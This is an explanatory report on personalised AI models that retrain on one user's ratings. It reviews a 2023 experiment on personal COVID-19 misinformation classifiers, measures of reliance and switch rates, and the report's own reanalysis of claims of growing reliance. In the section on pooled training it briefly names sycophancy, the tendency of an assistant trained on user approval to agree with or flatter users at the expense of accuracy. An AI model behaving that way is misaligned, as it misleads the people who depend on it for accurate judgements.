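# Reliance on a personalised AI that retrains on its user's feedback

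## What does it mean to rely on an AI trained on your own ratings?

A personal model is a machine-learning model that trains on one user's ratings and predicts how that user would judge new items. A familiar example is a junk-mail filter that learns from one person's "not junk" clicks. Researchers have also tried the approach on harder judgements. *Exploring the Use of Personalized AI for Identifying Misinformation on Social Media* (Jahanbakhsh, Katsis and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that predicted whether its user would find a given tweet accurate. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compares ways for people to build their own filters for unwanted YouTube comments.

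A personal model is an unusual adviser because everything it offers comes from the person it advises. If that person can see its predictions, the predictions may also influence the ratings it trains on next. So when the model's predictions come to match the user's ratings, the model may have learned the user's opinions, or the user may have started to follow the model. Most of the difficulty in this subject is telling which has happened.

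### The training cycle

Take an invented user, Ruth, who has a filter that learns which health posts she finds credible.

Ruth starts by marking thirty posts as credible or not credible. The program turns the text of each post into numbers and fits a classifier, a rule that maps those numbers to one of her two labels. The program uses no fact-checker's verdicts. If Ruth has marked three posts praising a useless remedy as credible, the classifier will tend to label a fourth credible too.

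The program then predicts a label for every post that Ruth has not yet rated. The designer can show these predictions beside the posts (the visible condition) or have the program record them without showing them (the hidden condition). Ruth keeps rating posts in both conditions. Once she has added enough new ratings, the program retrains on all her ratings and updates its predictions for the remaining posts. Each version of the model, from one retraining to the next, is an iteration. In the system that Jahanbakhsh and colleagues built, an iteration lasted until the user had supplied four more ratings. They chose a support vector machine, a light and fairly old type of classifier, so that it could retrain quickly while the user was still rating.

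Wang and colleagues describe the same cycle from the user's side as three activities: reviewing the model's outputs, giving feedback, and deciding whether the model is good enough or needs more feedback. They point out that most people use social media in many short sessions and that their preferences change over time, so a personal filter may keep retraining for as long as its owner uses it.

It matters whether users can see the AI's prediction when they rate something new. Suppose Ruth hesitates over a post that she would have marked credible, sees the prediction "not credible" and goes along with it. The program stores her rating just like one she reached alone, and the next iteration trains on both kinds. This is a feedback loop, a cycle in which a model's outputs influence the data on which it is next trained.

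### Three kinds of personalisation

Some systems adapt to their users differently from Ruth's filter. They differ in what the user's feedback changes, and in particular whether it changes the model's weights, which are the numbers set during training that determine the model's output.

Ruth's filter retrains a model for her alone, changing its weights. Doing this with a large language model, the kind of system behind chat assistants, would cost far too much if each person needed a full copy. *A Survey of Personalized Large Language Models* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual solution, which is to freeze the main model and train a small add-on, called an adapter, for each user. Even so, training-based personalisation has serious practical limits, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). It needs a lot of data from each user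 in areas where such data is often scarce, may overfit to one person's quirks, and takes more computation than the alternatives.

A developer can instead train one shared model on the feedback of many users. The weights still change, but for everybody, and any one person's ratings will normally count for little. Liu and colleagues describe one intermediate approach, in which all users share adapters that take a user identifier or profile as an extra input, so the output still varies from person to person. Chat assistants can also draw on pooled data. OpenAI, for example, states that it may use chats and saved memories to improve its models if the user has switched on the setting "Improve the model for everyone". Pooled approval carries a risk of sycophancy, an assistant's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy, because, as *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026)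 notes, people may rate a response well simply for agreeing with them.

The third arrangement leaves the model fixed and supplies it with a memory of the user. Liu and colleagues write this as

y = f(q ⊕ φ(C))

where q is the user's question, C is everything on record about the user, φ selects or summarises the relevant part, ⊕ joins it to the question, and f is the language model that produces the answer y. Nothing in this requires a change to the weights of f, although some systems do train the component that does the summarising. ChatGPT's memory fits the pattern. OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* gives the example of a user who once said they like Thai food and later asks what to have for lunch. Since April 2025, according to OpenAI, ChatGPT has also compiled memories in the background from past chats, without waiting for an instruction to remember something.

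A ChatGPT user may have memory on and also contribute to pooled training. What they type then affects their own next conversation through stored text and, much more faintly, everyone's conversations through the model's weights. Only per-user retraining gives one person's ratings full control over what a model learns next.

### Agreement is not reliance

Agreement is the share of items on which the user's submitted judgement equals the model's prediction. Reliance means letting the prediction determine or shift one's judgement. Researchers sometimes conflate the two. For instance, *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) uses "overall reliance" for the probability that a person's decision matches the model's, because it studied a setting in which people see the recommendation without first registering a decision of their own.

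Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, are stricter. They define a person's reliance level as

γ = Pr(a = y_AI | y_AI ≠ y_H)

Here a is the final decision, y_AI is the AI's recommendation, and y_H is the person's own prediction before any contact with the AI. Reliance is how often people go with the AI when its recommendation differs from their own prediction. It is undefined when the two match. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) makes the same point about experiments, noting that when someone's first decision already matches the advice, reliance can't be inferred from their sticking to it.

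Suppose Ruth and another user, Daniel, each judge 100 posts with their own model's predictions on screen. Suppose we also somehow know their unaided judgements, the ones they would have given without seeing a prediction.

| | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided judgement matches the prediction, and the user submits it | 80 | 60 |
| Unaided judgement differs, and the user adopts the prediction | 0 | 20 |
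| Unaided judgement differs, and the user keeps it | 20 | 20 |
| **Agreement** | 80 of 100 (80%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| **Switch rate** | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 of 40 (50%) |

Ruth and Daniel each agreed with 80% of their model's predictions. Ruth would have submitted the same 100 judgements with the predictions switched off, so her agreement rate is entirely due to how well her model predicts her. Daniel's model is much less accurate, and he reached 80% by giving way in half of the cases where he would have disagreed. Counting only agreements would miss this difference.

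The bottom row of the table is the switch rate, the share of cases in which a user who would have disagreed with the prediction adopts it. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) measures it directly. Participants answer a question alone, see the AI's answer and its stated confidence, and then give a final answer. The switch rate is calculated only from the questions on which the first answer and the AI's answer differ. Other papers may use a different denominator, which would make their figures hard to compare. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, describes a "switch fraction" as the percentage of decisions in which people change their first answer after seeing the advice. If that means all decisions, Daniel's figure falls from 50% to 20%.

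If Daniel's first answers aren't recorded, an observer sees that he agreed with the AI 80 times and disagreed 20 times, but can't tell that he would have given 60 of those 80 answers anyway and took the other 20 from the AI. This is why 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed include a stage in which people decide before they see the advice.

Asking people for a first answer, however, changes the behaviour under study. *Decoding AI's Nudge* (2024) notes that making people deliberate before they see a recommendation may reduce over-reliance, but may also increase under-reliance, where they reject correct advice. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues decided against before-and-after judgements because they expected that people who had just judged a tweet would probably stick to their view whatever the model predicted. Instead, they compared agreement on tweets with visible predictions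 against agreement on different tweets with hidden ones.

This kind of comparison estimates switching rather than observing it directly, so it is weaker evidence. Say Daniel judges another 100 posts with the predictions hidden and agrees with the model on 60. The 20 extra agreements when he could see the predictions suggest that he adopted about half of the 40 he would otherwise have rejected. That inference holds only if the two sets of posts are equally hard and the model is equally good on both. The estimate also measures only the net change. If seeing the predictions led Daniel to reject five he would otherwise have agreed with, he must have adopted 25 others to reach 80 agreements.

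Studies often report such comparisons as odds ratios. The odds of agreement are the agreements divided by the disagreements, so Daniel's odds are 80/20 = 4 with visible predictions and 60/40 = 1.5 with hidden ones. The odds ratio is 4/1.5, or about 2.7, where 1 would mean no difference. Daniel agreed only a third more often with visible predictions (80 versus 60), so the ratio does not mean that he agreed 2.7 times as often.

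### Wrong about the facts, or wrong about the user

Over-reliance means adopting a wrong prediction, so identifying it requires a standard for what counts as wrong. In most research, the standard is the correct answer to a question or the correct diagnosis of a patient. Even with such a standard, researchers disagree about which cases to count. Raees and Papangelis found ten studies that use what they call the traditional view, in which a person over-relies whenever both the AI and the person's final answer are wrong. This includes people who were already wrong before they saw the AI's advice. Another ten studies consider only cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice, which excludes those people.

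Guo and colleagues object to any case-by-case scoring of reliance. If an adviser is right in nine out of ten disagreements, someone who always defers will adopt a wrong answer one time in ten, and case-by-case scoring will count each of those errors as over-reliance, even if deferring was the best policy available. They instead define over-reliance as following the AI more often than a rational decision-maker with the same information would.

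A personal model adds a problem of its own. Its target is the user's opinion, so a prediction can be wrong about the facts, wrong about the user, or both. Ruth's filter could produce any of these:

- A post claims that COVID-19 vaccines cause infertility, which is false. Ruth believes it. The filter predicts "credible" and she marks it credible. The prediction is wrong about the facts and exactly right about Ruth. She has not switched, so there is no sign of reliance, yet the traditional count would record over-reliance.
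- A post explains that antibiotics do not work against viruses, which is true. Left alone, Ruth would reject it. The filter predicts "credible" because the wording resembles posts she has accepted. The prediction is right about the facts and wrong about Ruth. If she adopts it she gains by the first standard and over-relies by the second.
- A post blames 5G masts for spreading the coronavirus. Ruth would reject this, but she has accepted several posts by the same author and the filter predicts "credible". The prediction is wrong about both. With only two labels to choose from, this can happen only when the user's own judgement was correct, so adopting the prediction always swaps a right answer for a wrong one.

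The standard for over-reliance depends on what the model is for. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues define the danger mainly by the user's own judgement. They worry that the model will mispredict and the user will come to believe something they would have called inaccurate had they stopped to think. On that standard, every switch to the model's answer is over-reliance, because a prediction that differs from the user's unaided judgement is a misprediction by definition. A diagnostic aid is different, since a doctor who switches may be switching to the right answer. Ruth can't easily defend deferring to her filter by saying that it knows more than she does, because, as Jahanbakhsh and colleagues write, such a model "does not offer insights beyond what the user already knows". One of their participants disliked the premise for this reason, and wrote "I would prefer the truth" about the prospect of an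 AI that catered to their own sense of what was right.

The user's own judgement can vary, which makes it an imperfect standard. Wang and colleagues had each participant label 100 comments in advance and treated those labels as that person's ground truth, but warn that people may label inconsistently as their preferences change. If Ruth would accept a post on Monday and reject it on Tuesday, a prediction that sways her has overridden little. Her hurried judgement can also differ from her considered one. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues hoped that a personal model might remind people of what they think when they are not thinking carefully, and a user who adopts a prediction for that reason has arguably moved closer to her own view. An experiment that uses the user's own judgement as its standard therefore has to specify how much thought went into that judgement.

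Often, though, there is no standard other than the user's own judgement. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, notes that personal and moral questions may have no single correct answer. A filter that learns which comments one person finds offensive also has no outside standard, so it can be wrong only by mispredicting that person's judgement.

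## What happened when people saw predictions from their own misinformation model?

Jahanbakhsh and colleagues presented their experiment in April 2023 at CHI, a leading academic conference on how people use computers. Earlier research had found that people share fewer falsehoods if they have to assess a post's accuracy first, but nobody will assess every post in a feed. A model trained on someone's past assessments might predict their judgement of the rest. It could then flag posts that its user would probably disbelieve, or prompt the user to think again before sharing one. The researchers wanted to learn what people thought of such a tool, and whether seeing its predictions would change the judgements it was meant to predict. They did not claim that it would work better than moderation by the platforms.

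### The tweets and the task

Each participant judged 78 different tweets about COVID-19, split into three feeds of 26. They marked each tweet "accurate" or "inaccurate" and rated their confidence on a five-point scale. In each feed, they also had to write a reason for at least three of their judgements.

Most of the tweets were from around mid-July 2022. One researcher read 2,100 of them, and 103 met the team's criteria. A tweet had to make a checkable claim and make sense without the rest of its thread, and it could not be about statistics that might soon go out of date. The team then tried to balance the two sides of each dispute, such as whether masks work, whether vaccines are safe and whether the virus was man-made. This produced only 50 tweets, so they filled the remaining places at random.

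Participants saw an author's name and picture with each tweet. The researchers kept the real details of institutions and verified users but gave everyone else an invented identity, such as Iconic Iguana. They also protected the authors' privacy by disabling copying, which made it harder for participants to look up a tweet.

### Two models for each person

To compare the two conditions fairly, the researchers needed a model that was equally good in both. A single model that kept learning would have had 26 of the participant's judgements to train on at the start of the second feed and 52 at the start of the third, so higher agreement on the third feed might have been due only to a better model.

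Each participant had two models. Both learned from the first feed, called the seeding feed, and were identical at the end of it. During the second feed, one model predicted the participant's judgements without showing them the predictions and retrained on their answers, while the other stayed unchanged. During the third feed, the unchanged model was used, starting from its state after the seeding feed, and the participant saw its predictions on screen.

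| | Seeding feed | Hidden condition | Visible condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tweets** | 26, the same for everyone | 26, drawn at random for each person | The remaining 26 |
| **Predictions on screen** | No | No | Yes |
| **Model that retrains** | Both, on the same data | Hidden model only | Visible model only |
| **Judgements available to it at the start** | 0 | 26 | 26 |
| **Judgements available to it by the end** | 26 | 52 | 52 |

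Two identical models can still diverge if one gets easier tweets or gets the most informative ones earlier, so the program split the 52 later tweets at random for each person. It also let participants judge only four tweets at a time, from the top down, though they could read the whole feed. Without this limit, people who could see the predictions might have started with the tweets the model got wrong. Agreement would then have started unusually low, and the visible model would have improved faster than the hidden one because its errors were corrected first.

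Any one participant may still have had harder tweets in one condition than in the other, but these random differences should largely cancel out over many people. But randomising the tweets does not control for changes in the participants, because everyone did the hidden condition first.

### The model and the screen

The support vector machines ran in Label Sleuth, an open-source program for building text classifiers. It trained a participant's first model once they had marked four tweets as inaccurate. The researchers found by trial and error that it worked best to retrain after every four labels, including changes to earlier ones. A lower threshold would have wasted time on new versions that changed nothing or whose predictions kept flipping, while with a higher one participants might hardly have seen their model respond to their labels.

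A feed of 26 tweets allowed about six retrainings. Each took around a minute, during which participants could keep judging tweets. Having to write reasons slowed them down a little, which gave the model more time to retrain.

The model used only the text of a tweet. The researchers left out the author and date because any one author appeared too rarely for the model to learn from. So a participant who believed a tweet because it came from the American Psychiatric Association was using information the model did not have.

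In the visible condition, participants saw the model's prediction beside each tweet. The instructions asked them to help the AI learn by indicating whether they agreed with its prediction, which they did by marking the tweet accurate or inaccurate. After each retraining, a side panel listed the tweets whose predictions had changed and counted the changes in each direction. A border and a notification icon marked the most recent changes. Participants could bring the listed tweets into view and decide whether their AI was improving.

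Besides seeing a label, participants in the visible condition watched the model respond to them, and the instructions presented each judgement as agreeing or disagreeing with an AI. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of all three and can't isolate the effect of the label.

### Who took part

The researchers recruited people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, and paid $17 for about an hour's work. After removing spam, they had 65 participants. They then excluded four whose written answers were unintelligible, leaving 61.

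A bug in Label Sleuth stopped one or both models from retraining for 11 of the 61 people, so the comparison of conditions uses the other 50. The survey results come from 54 people, because the researchers kept anyone whose visible model had worked properly. A failure in the hidden model could not have affected what those people saw.

The median participant was between 35 and 44 and had an associate degree, a two-year college qualification. Institutional privacy rules prevented the researchers from recording participants' political leaning. This is a gap because opinion on COVID-19 in the United States largely followed party lines.

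### How far the predictions swayed people

The researchers measured agreement by comparing each submitted judgement with the model's most recent prediction at the time. Participants agreed with 65.6% of hidden predictions and 74.7% of visible ones. With 1,300 judgements in each condition, the difference is about 118 agreements, or between two and three tweets per person in a feed of 26.

The raw percentages give an odds ratio of about 1.55. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues report 1.60, with a confidence interval from 1.33 to 1.92, from a logistic regression (a statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes) that allowed for some people and some tweets being easier to predict than others. An effect this large would be very unlikely to arise by chance (p < 0.001). Whether the predictions were visible explains only about 1.4% of the variation in agreement, while the full model, which includes differences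 between people and between tweets, explains about 18%.

The researchers do not give a switch rate, but it can be estimated from these figures in the same way as for Daniel. Participants rejected 34.4% of the hidden predictions and 25.3% of the visible ones, which implies a net switch rate of about 26% (9.1/34.4) among predictions they would otherwise have rejected.

The participants had little reason to defer to the AI. The hidden model matched their two-way judgements less than two-thirds of the time, and a coin toss would match half on average. Participants knew that the AI was learning from them and could make mistakes, and their job was to correct it. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the predictions still swayed participants. They also report that the gap between the conditions widened as the models retrained, and disappeared for judgements that participants had backed with a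 written reason.

### Confidence

Some participants excused the AI's mistakes by saying that they had not been sure of the answer themselves. The researchers checked this in the hidden condition, where the predictions could not have affected anyone, and found that the model was more likely to agree with participants when they were more confident. Each extra point of confidence multiplied the odds of agreement by 1.25 (1.13 to 1.39), so the odds were about 2.4 times as high at the highest rating as at the lowest. The model had no access to the confidence ratings, so it could not have been giving more weight to the firmer judgements.

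The model erred more often on tweets that people were unsure about, and they might have judged those tweets differently on another day. The switching looks less serious if it happened mainly on the same tweets, because participants were then mostly giving up weak opinions. This seems likely, but Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did not test whether visible predictions had more influence on people who were less sure.

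They did test whether seeing that an AI agreed with them made people more certain of their views, and found no significant effect. Where participants and the model agreed, confidence was 0.08 points higher with visible predictions than with hidden ones (0.00 to 0.17, p = 0.062). Where they disagreed, it was 0.07 points higher (−0.09 to 0.23, p = 0.41).

This result makes a large effect over a single session unlikely, but a small one may have gone unnoticed. The comparison is also flawed because the agreements in the visible condition include judgements that people switched, which they may well have held less firmly. That would lower average confidence and could hide a small rise among people who already agreed with the model. The researchers also note that someone who uses such a tool for a long time may react differently.

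### What participants thought of the tool

In the survey, 36 of 54 participants (67%) rated the AI "somewhat good" or better at predicting their assessments, and 35 (65%) thought it had improved at least a moderate amount. These ratings may overstate its accuracy. Participants had agreed with the predictions they saw about three-quarters of the time, partly because the predictions had swayed them, and they could not know how often the AI would have matched their unaided judgement.

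People complained mostly about particular errors. Eleven said the AI had got obvious tweets wrong. Many offered explanations for its mistakes. Seventeen thought it struggled with certain subtopics, and eleven blamed tweets that had complicated links and citations, or had none. Three thought it was going by keywords without understanding what the tweets meant, which is fairly accurate for a model of this type. Another three blamed themselves for misleading the AI by misunderstanding a tweet.

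Opinions on the model's usefulness were lukewarm on average (2.69 out of 5) and varied widely (standard deviation 1.33). The most common argument for it, made by 25 participants, was that it could serve as a first filter for blatantly false content. Twelve said it would not help with the way they used social media. Some of them wanted to think for themselves or already checked posts on their own, and others did not go there for trustworthy information. Nine objected to the idea of personal assessments. Most of these wanted a single truth or the verdict of experts, and the rest feared echo chambers.

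Participants also rated seven approaches to moderation, two of which used personal models. The others ranged from platforms removing posts with their own AI to users choosing whose assessments they would see. No approach was a clear favourite, and each had strong supporters and opponents. Three participants opposed personalised moderation because they believed the truth is objective, but these three disagreed with one another on 12 of the 78 tweets.

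### What the experiment leaves open

The biggest omission is that the researchers did not report whether participants' judgements were factually right, or whether seeing predictions made them more or less accurate. Scientists have shown many of the claims in the tweets to be false, and the researchers told participants afterwards that fact-checkers had rejected some of them. The 118 extra agreements could all have moved people towards the truth, all away from it, or some each way.

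Whether these predictions make a user's judgements more or less accurate probably depends on the user. Suppose someone who generally accepts medical advice briefly believes a false tweet about vaccines. Their model may well predict "inaccurate", and following it would correct the mistake. A model trained by someone who distrusts vaccines would tend to push its user towards believing the tweet. Sangwan and Mäkitalo (2025), in *Context, Credibility, and Control*, describe a 2022 study by Lu and colleagues in which AI credibility labels moved people's beliefs towards the model's prediction whether or not it was correct. If personal predictions work in the same way, their effect on accuracy will depend largely on how well informed the user already was.

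The experiment also can't show whether it mattered that the model was personal, because every participant saw predictions from a model of themselves. Nobody saw predictions from a general model, a model of somebody else, or a random number generator. People may be more willing to follow an AI that has learned their opinions, or they may follow any label next to a tweet. The researchers didn't follow up with participants to see whether a swayed judgement became a lasting belief or affected what they shared.

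The study's set-up limits how far the result generalises. It used English-language tweets on one subject and 50 paid crowd workers, and it allowed only two answers. It also presented a roughly balanced mix of opposing claims, whereas real feeds tend to contain fewer posts that contradict the user's views.

Participants had to judge every tweet, which the researchers suspect made them think harder than they would while scrolling. If so, the AI's influence could be larger in everyday use. But participants were also told to say whether they agreed with the AI, which may have drawn more attention to its predictions than an ordinary label would get.

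The model was weak even for 2023 and had at most 52 examples to learn from. A better one would make fewer mistakes, giving people fewer occasions to switch, but they might defer to it more readily when it did make one, so the size of the net effect is hard to guess. Instead of rating examples, users could also write rules or instruct a large language model, the two alternatives that Wang and colleagues compared with labelling.

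### Replications and later work

No replication of the experiment appears to have been published by October 2026. An April 2026 copy of Jahanbakhsh's CV lists none, and her later work on moderation took other directions.

In *A Browser Extension for in-place Signaling and Assessment of Misinformation*, Jahanbakhsh and Karger (2024) used people's assessments where the earlier system had used a model. For two weeks, 32 users assessed the accuracy of web pages and saw assessments from sources they had chosen to trust. In *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?*, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2025) returned to personal AI, but for distressing content. Users describe in words what they want to avoid, and the system blurs, redraws or rewrites that part of a post. It does not show users a prediction of their own verdict, so it does not test whether they would follow one.

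*Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) compares advice with and without personalisation, which Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did not do in their 2023 study. Personalisation based on the user's context changed participants' decisions and raised their average rating of the AI's influence on them from 4.46 to 5.20. This supports the idea that personalisation can add to an AI's influence, although the study did not test a model that retrains on the user's own judgements.

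*Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants gave feedback to a text classifier over several rounds. Participants waited 45 seconds between rounds while the model supposedly adjusted to their answers, but the retraining was staged, and everyone saw the same outputs in the same order.

The most similar later experiment is in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026). In each of five rounds, 201 participants chose between taking one box and taking two, then learned what an AI had predicted. The AI never changed how it made predictions. When it always predicted two boxes, more participants took two as the rounds went on, so its predictions became more accurate.

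That is not clear evidence of deference. The task resembles Newcomb's problem, a decision theory puzzle in which the contents of one box depend on what the predictor expected, so participants may just have learned which choice paid better. Even so, agreement between participants and the AI grew over the rounds, although the AI learned nothing about them.

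## Why does agreement grow, and does the widening gap show growing reliance?

As the models in the tweet experiment retrained, their predictions matched participants' judgements more often, and the match improved faster for models whose predictions people could see. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues concluded that the models were learning, and that people who see an AI's predictions come to rely on it more over time. The evidence for learning is good, but the evidence for growing reliance is much weaker, because the way the researchers scored the models can produce such a widening gap even if people are as easily swayed on the first tweet as on the last.

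### The iteration analysis

The overall agreement rates, 65.6% against 74.7%, compare each judgement only with the latest prediction at the time. To study change over time, the researchers also checked whether each version of a participant's model, including earlier ones, correctly predicted the judgement that the participant eventually submitted for each tweet in the later feed. They call this a "post-mortem analysis".

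Imagine Daniel had taken part. The third version of his visible model, from the seeding feed, predicts that he will call a certain tweet accurate. He doesn't reach that tweet until the third feed, when the ninth version is running. The analysis compares his answer with the predictions of the third version and the others up to the ninth, although he saw only the ninth version's prediction when he answered.

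The researchers left out the seeding tweets, on which the two models would perform identically. Once a participant had moved on to a later feed, the researchers scored each new version only on tweets the participant had not yet judged. They then fitted a logistic regression to the resulting 22,263 pairs of predictions and judgements.

| | Odds ratio for agreement | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
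| Visible model compared with hidden model at the start | 0.98 | 0.89 to 1.09 |
| Each further iteration of the hidden model | 1.06 | 1.05 to 1.08 |
| Extra factor per iteration for the visible model | 1.05 | 1.03 to 1.07 |

The two models start with the same odds of agreement. Each iteration then multiplies those odds by 1.06 for the hidden model and by 1.06 × 1.05, or about 1.11, for the visible one. Over ten iterations, roughly a full session, the odds grow by a factor of 1.8 for the hidden model and 2.9 for the visible model. If both began at 55% agreement (an assumed figure), the hidden model would reach 69% and the visible model 78%. The visible model's odds would then be 1.63 times the hidden model's, or between 1.34 and 1.97 times using the ends of the confidence interval around 1.05.

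The hidden model's improvement is good evidence of learning. Nobody saw its predictions, so they could not have affected the judgements, and a better match must mean better predictions. Comparing the participant's answers with the predictions of earlier versions is also valid because, unlike with the visible model, the answers would have been the same whatever those versions had predicted.

### A constant switch rate should make the gap shrink

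Let a be the share of items on which the prediction matches the user's unaided judgement, and let s be the switch rate. Users agree with all the predictions that match their own view, plus a fraction s of the rest:

visible agreement = a + s(1 − a)

This assumes that nobody abandons a judgement because the AI agrees with it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) make the same assumption in *Beyond AI advice*, which compares ways of combining human and AI decisions.

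The experiment's averages give s = 0.26, the same net rate as before, if both models predicted unaided judgements equally well. If the visible model would instead have matched 68% of unaided judgements, s falls to 0.21, and at 70% it falls to 0.16.

A value of 0.26 is similar to switch rates from other tasks. In a lie-detection experiment, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024) found that people switched to the AI's guess in about 21% of cases where their own differed. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports higher rates, 48% when the AI was right and 34% when it was wrong. Berger and colleagues combined ten datasets, from skin cancer diagnosis to news headlines, and found that people adopted opposing advice 34% of the time when it was correct and about 20% when it was not.

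Some of those ten datasets had only final answers. For these, Berger and colleagues divided the difference between the advised and unadvised groups by the share of the unadvised group who disagreed with the AI. The same calculation gives 0.26 here, except that they did it case by case and set the rate to zero wherever people had moved away from the advice. The "switch fraction" in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also corresponds to s, because its denominator includes only decisions where the person initially disagreed with the AI.

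If the model improves while s stays at 0.26, the gap between visible and hidden agreement, s(1 − a), shrinks as a rises. This is because a better model makes fewer wrong predictions for people to adopt.

| Agreement without influence (a) | Visible agreement | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 70.4% | 10.4 points | 1.59 |
| 70% | 77.8% | 7.8 points | 1.50 |
| 80% | 85.2% | 5.2 points | 1.44 |

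The last column shows the odds ratio because Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used it to measure the gap, and a gap in percentage points can shrink while the odds ratio grows. With a constant switch rate, both shrink. But they found that the odds ratio grew by about 5% per iteration, so either people switched more readily over time or something else widened the gap.

### The gap appeared before anyone saw a prediction

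In an appendix, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues repeat the analysis using only the model versions from the seeding feed, when each participant's two models were still identical. The program split the later tweets between the two models at random, so neither should have had an easier set.

The gap was already widening in the seeding feed. The odds of agreement rose by a factor of 1.07 per iteration for the hidden model (1.03 to 1.12), and by a further factor of 1.07 for the visible model (1.00 to 1.13, p = 0.04). The second result is only just significant, but the estimated growth is, if anything, slightly faster than the 1.05 in the full analysis. As the researchers note, the gap was smaller overall in the seeding feed, but it had fewer iterations to grow.

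Participants can't have been relying increasingly on predictions they had not yet seen. The researchers' explanation is that they scored the early versions against judgements people made later, under the influence of later versions. Retraining changes only a few predictions, so if an early version of the visible model predicts "inaccurate", the version on screen during the third feed probably will too. A participant who follows the prediction on screen will then also appear to have agreed with the early version. This doesn't raise agreement with the hidden model, because participants don't see its predictions.

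The researchers use this to explain why a gap exists during seeding. They don't discuss what it means for their main finding, even though the full analysis scores the models the same way and includes all the seeding versions.

Model versions trained during the seeding feed probably supply more than half of the data behind the claim of growing reliance. If a participant's fourth "inaccurate" label comes on the eighth tweet, their first model is trained at that point and another version follows every four labels, making five versions during the seeding feed. Each is scored on all 26 later tweets, which gives 130 pairs of version and tweet. Six more versions follow in the next feed, scored on the 24, 20, 16, 12, 8 and 4 tweets still to be judged, which adds 84 pairs. The total is 214 for one model and 21,400 for the 100 models of 50 people, close to the actual 22,263. On this reconstruction,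 about three-fifths of the data comes from versions trained before the participant saw any prediction.

### How later switching changes the scores of earlier versions

The same reasoning explains why the gap would widen from one version to the next. The derivation below is this report's own, not the paper's. Because it relies on published averages, it can show that retrospective scoring could produce the pattern, but not that it did.

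Suppose Daniel judges 100 posts and switches on 20 of them, as before. Suppose also that on 14 of those 20, an early version of his model predicted the same label as the one he later saw. The early version was wrong about his unaided judgement on these 14 posts, but his switching makes it look right. On the other six, it predicted the opposite label. Since there are only two labels, this was Daniel's unaided judgement, so the early version was right about him but now looks wrong. His switching has added 14 agreements and removed six, a net gain of eight.

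A later version, closer to the one on screen, might match the displayed prediction on 18 of the 20 posts. It gains 18 agreements and loses two, a net gain of 16. The version Daniel saw gains all 20. The gap rises from 8 to 16 to 20 points, although each comparison uses the same 20 switches and Daniel's behaviour hasn't changed.

To put this in general terms, take the items where the displayed prediction differs from the user's unaided judgement, and let q be the chance that the earlier version made the same prediction as the displayed one. A share s(1 − a) of all judgements are switches. Each switch adds an agreement with probability q and removes one with probability 1 − q, so:

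measured gap = s(1 − a)[q − (1 − q)] = s(1 − a)(2q − 1)

Here a is the accuracy of the displayed prediction, not of the earlier version. At q = 0.5, the earlier version matches the displayed prediction half the time on these items, and the gap is zero. At q = 1, the formula reduces to s(1 − a), the gap for predictions that people saw.

The experiment's averages give s(1 − a) = 0.091. The table shows the gap for three values of q. Its conversion of the gap into an odds ratio also depends on the assumption that earlier versions match the displayed prediction equally often whether or not it is right about the user.

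| q | Hidden agreement | Visible agreement | Gap | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 56.2% | 59.9% | 3.6 points | 1.16 |
| 0.9 | 62.5% | 69.8% | 7.3 points | 1.39 |
| 1 | 65.6% | 74.7% | 9.1 points | 1.55 |

The switch rate is 0.26 in every row. If q rose from 0.7 to 1 over seven iterations, the odds of agreement would grow by a factor of about 1.06 per iteration for the hidden model, and by a further factor of 1.04 for the visible one. The regression gave 1.06 and 1.05. The close match is partly luck, because the researchers do not report q and a different starting value would give different rates. If the same rise took ten iterations, the extra factor would be about 1.03, at the bottom of the reported confidence interval. Still, retrospective scoring could explain most or all of the widening gap without any growth in reliance.

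The seeding analysis is especially informative because it scores every version against the same 26 judgements in each condition, so the five versions differ only in how well they match the participant's final answers. If people switched more readily as the third feed went on, the average number of switches would rise and the gap would be larger for every seeding version, but this could not make the gap grow from the first version to the fifth.

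After seeding, the remaining tweets are those that people judge later, with a better model, so a rises, which tends to narrow the gap. Fewer retrainings also separate each version from the one on screen, so q rises, which tends to widen the gap. Any real growth in switching would be mixed in with these two effects.

The formula also assumes that a person's readiness to switch doesn't depend on whether an earlier version of the model had made the same prediction. This may be slightly wrong, because the interface highlighted recently changed predictions, which might have made people more suspicious of a new prediction or more inclined to think the model had corrected itself.

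### Did people come to trust the model more?

None of this rules out growing reliance. People might have become more willing to accept the model's predictions after seeing it respond to their corrections. In other studies, trust grew with repeated use, but mostly under conditions this experiment lacked.

Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, had students answer two-choice questions on physics, logic and probability, then discuss some of them with an AI adviser. In their first experiment, participants learned the right answer after each conversation. When an adviser that was always correct disagreed with a participant, it persuaded them 80% of the time in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. The figure fell from 77% to 54% for an adviser that was right half the time, and from 56% to 35% for one that was always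 wrong.

The rise from 80% to 95% comes from an exploratory analysis. Forty-two people had the reliable adviser, and it disagreed with them in only half of these conversations, so each percentage is based on roughly 20 people. When Jones and colleagues stopped telling participants the right answers, the adviser's track record no longer made a difference. Across their four experiments, people tended to rely heavily on AI advisers from the start and to reduce their reliance only when they had evidence of errors.

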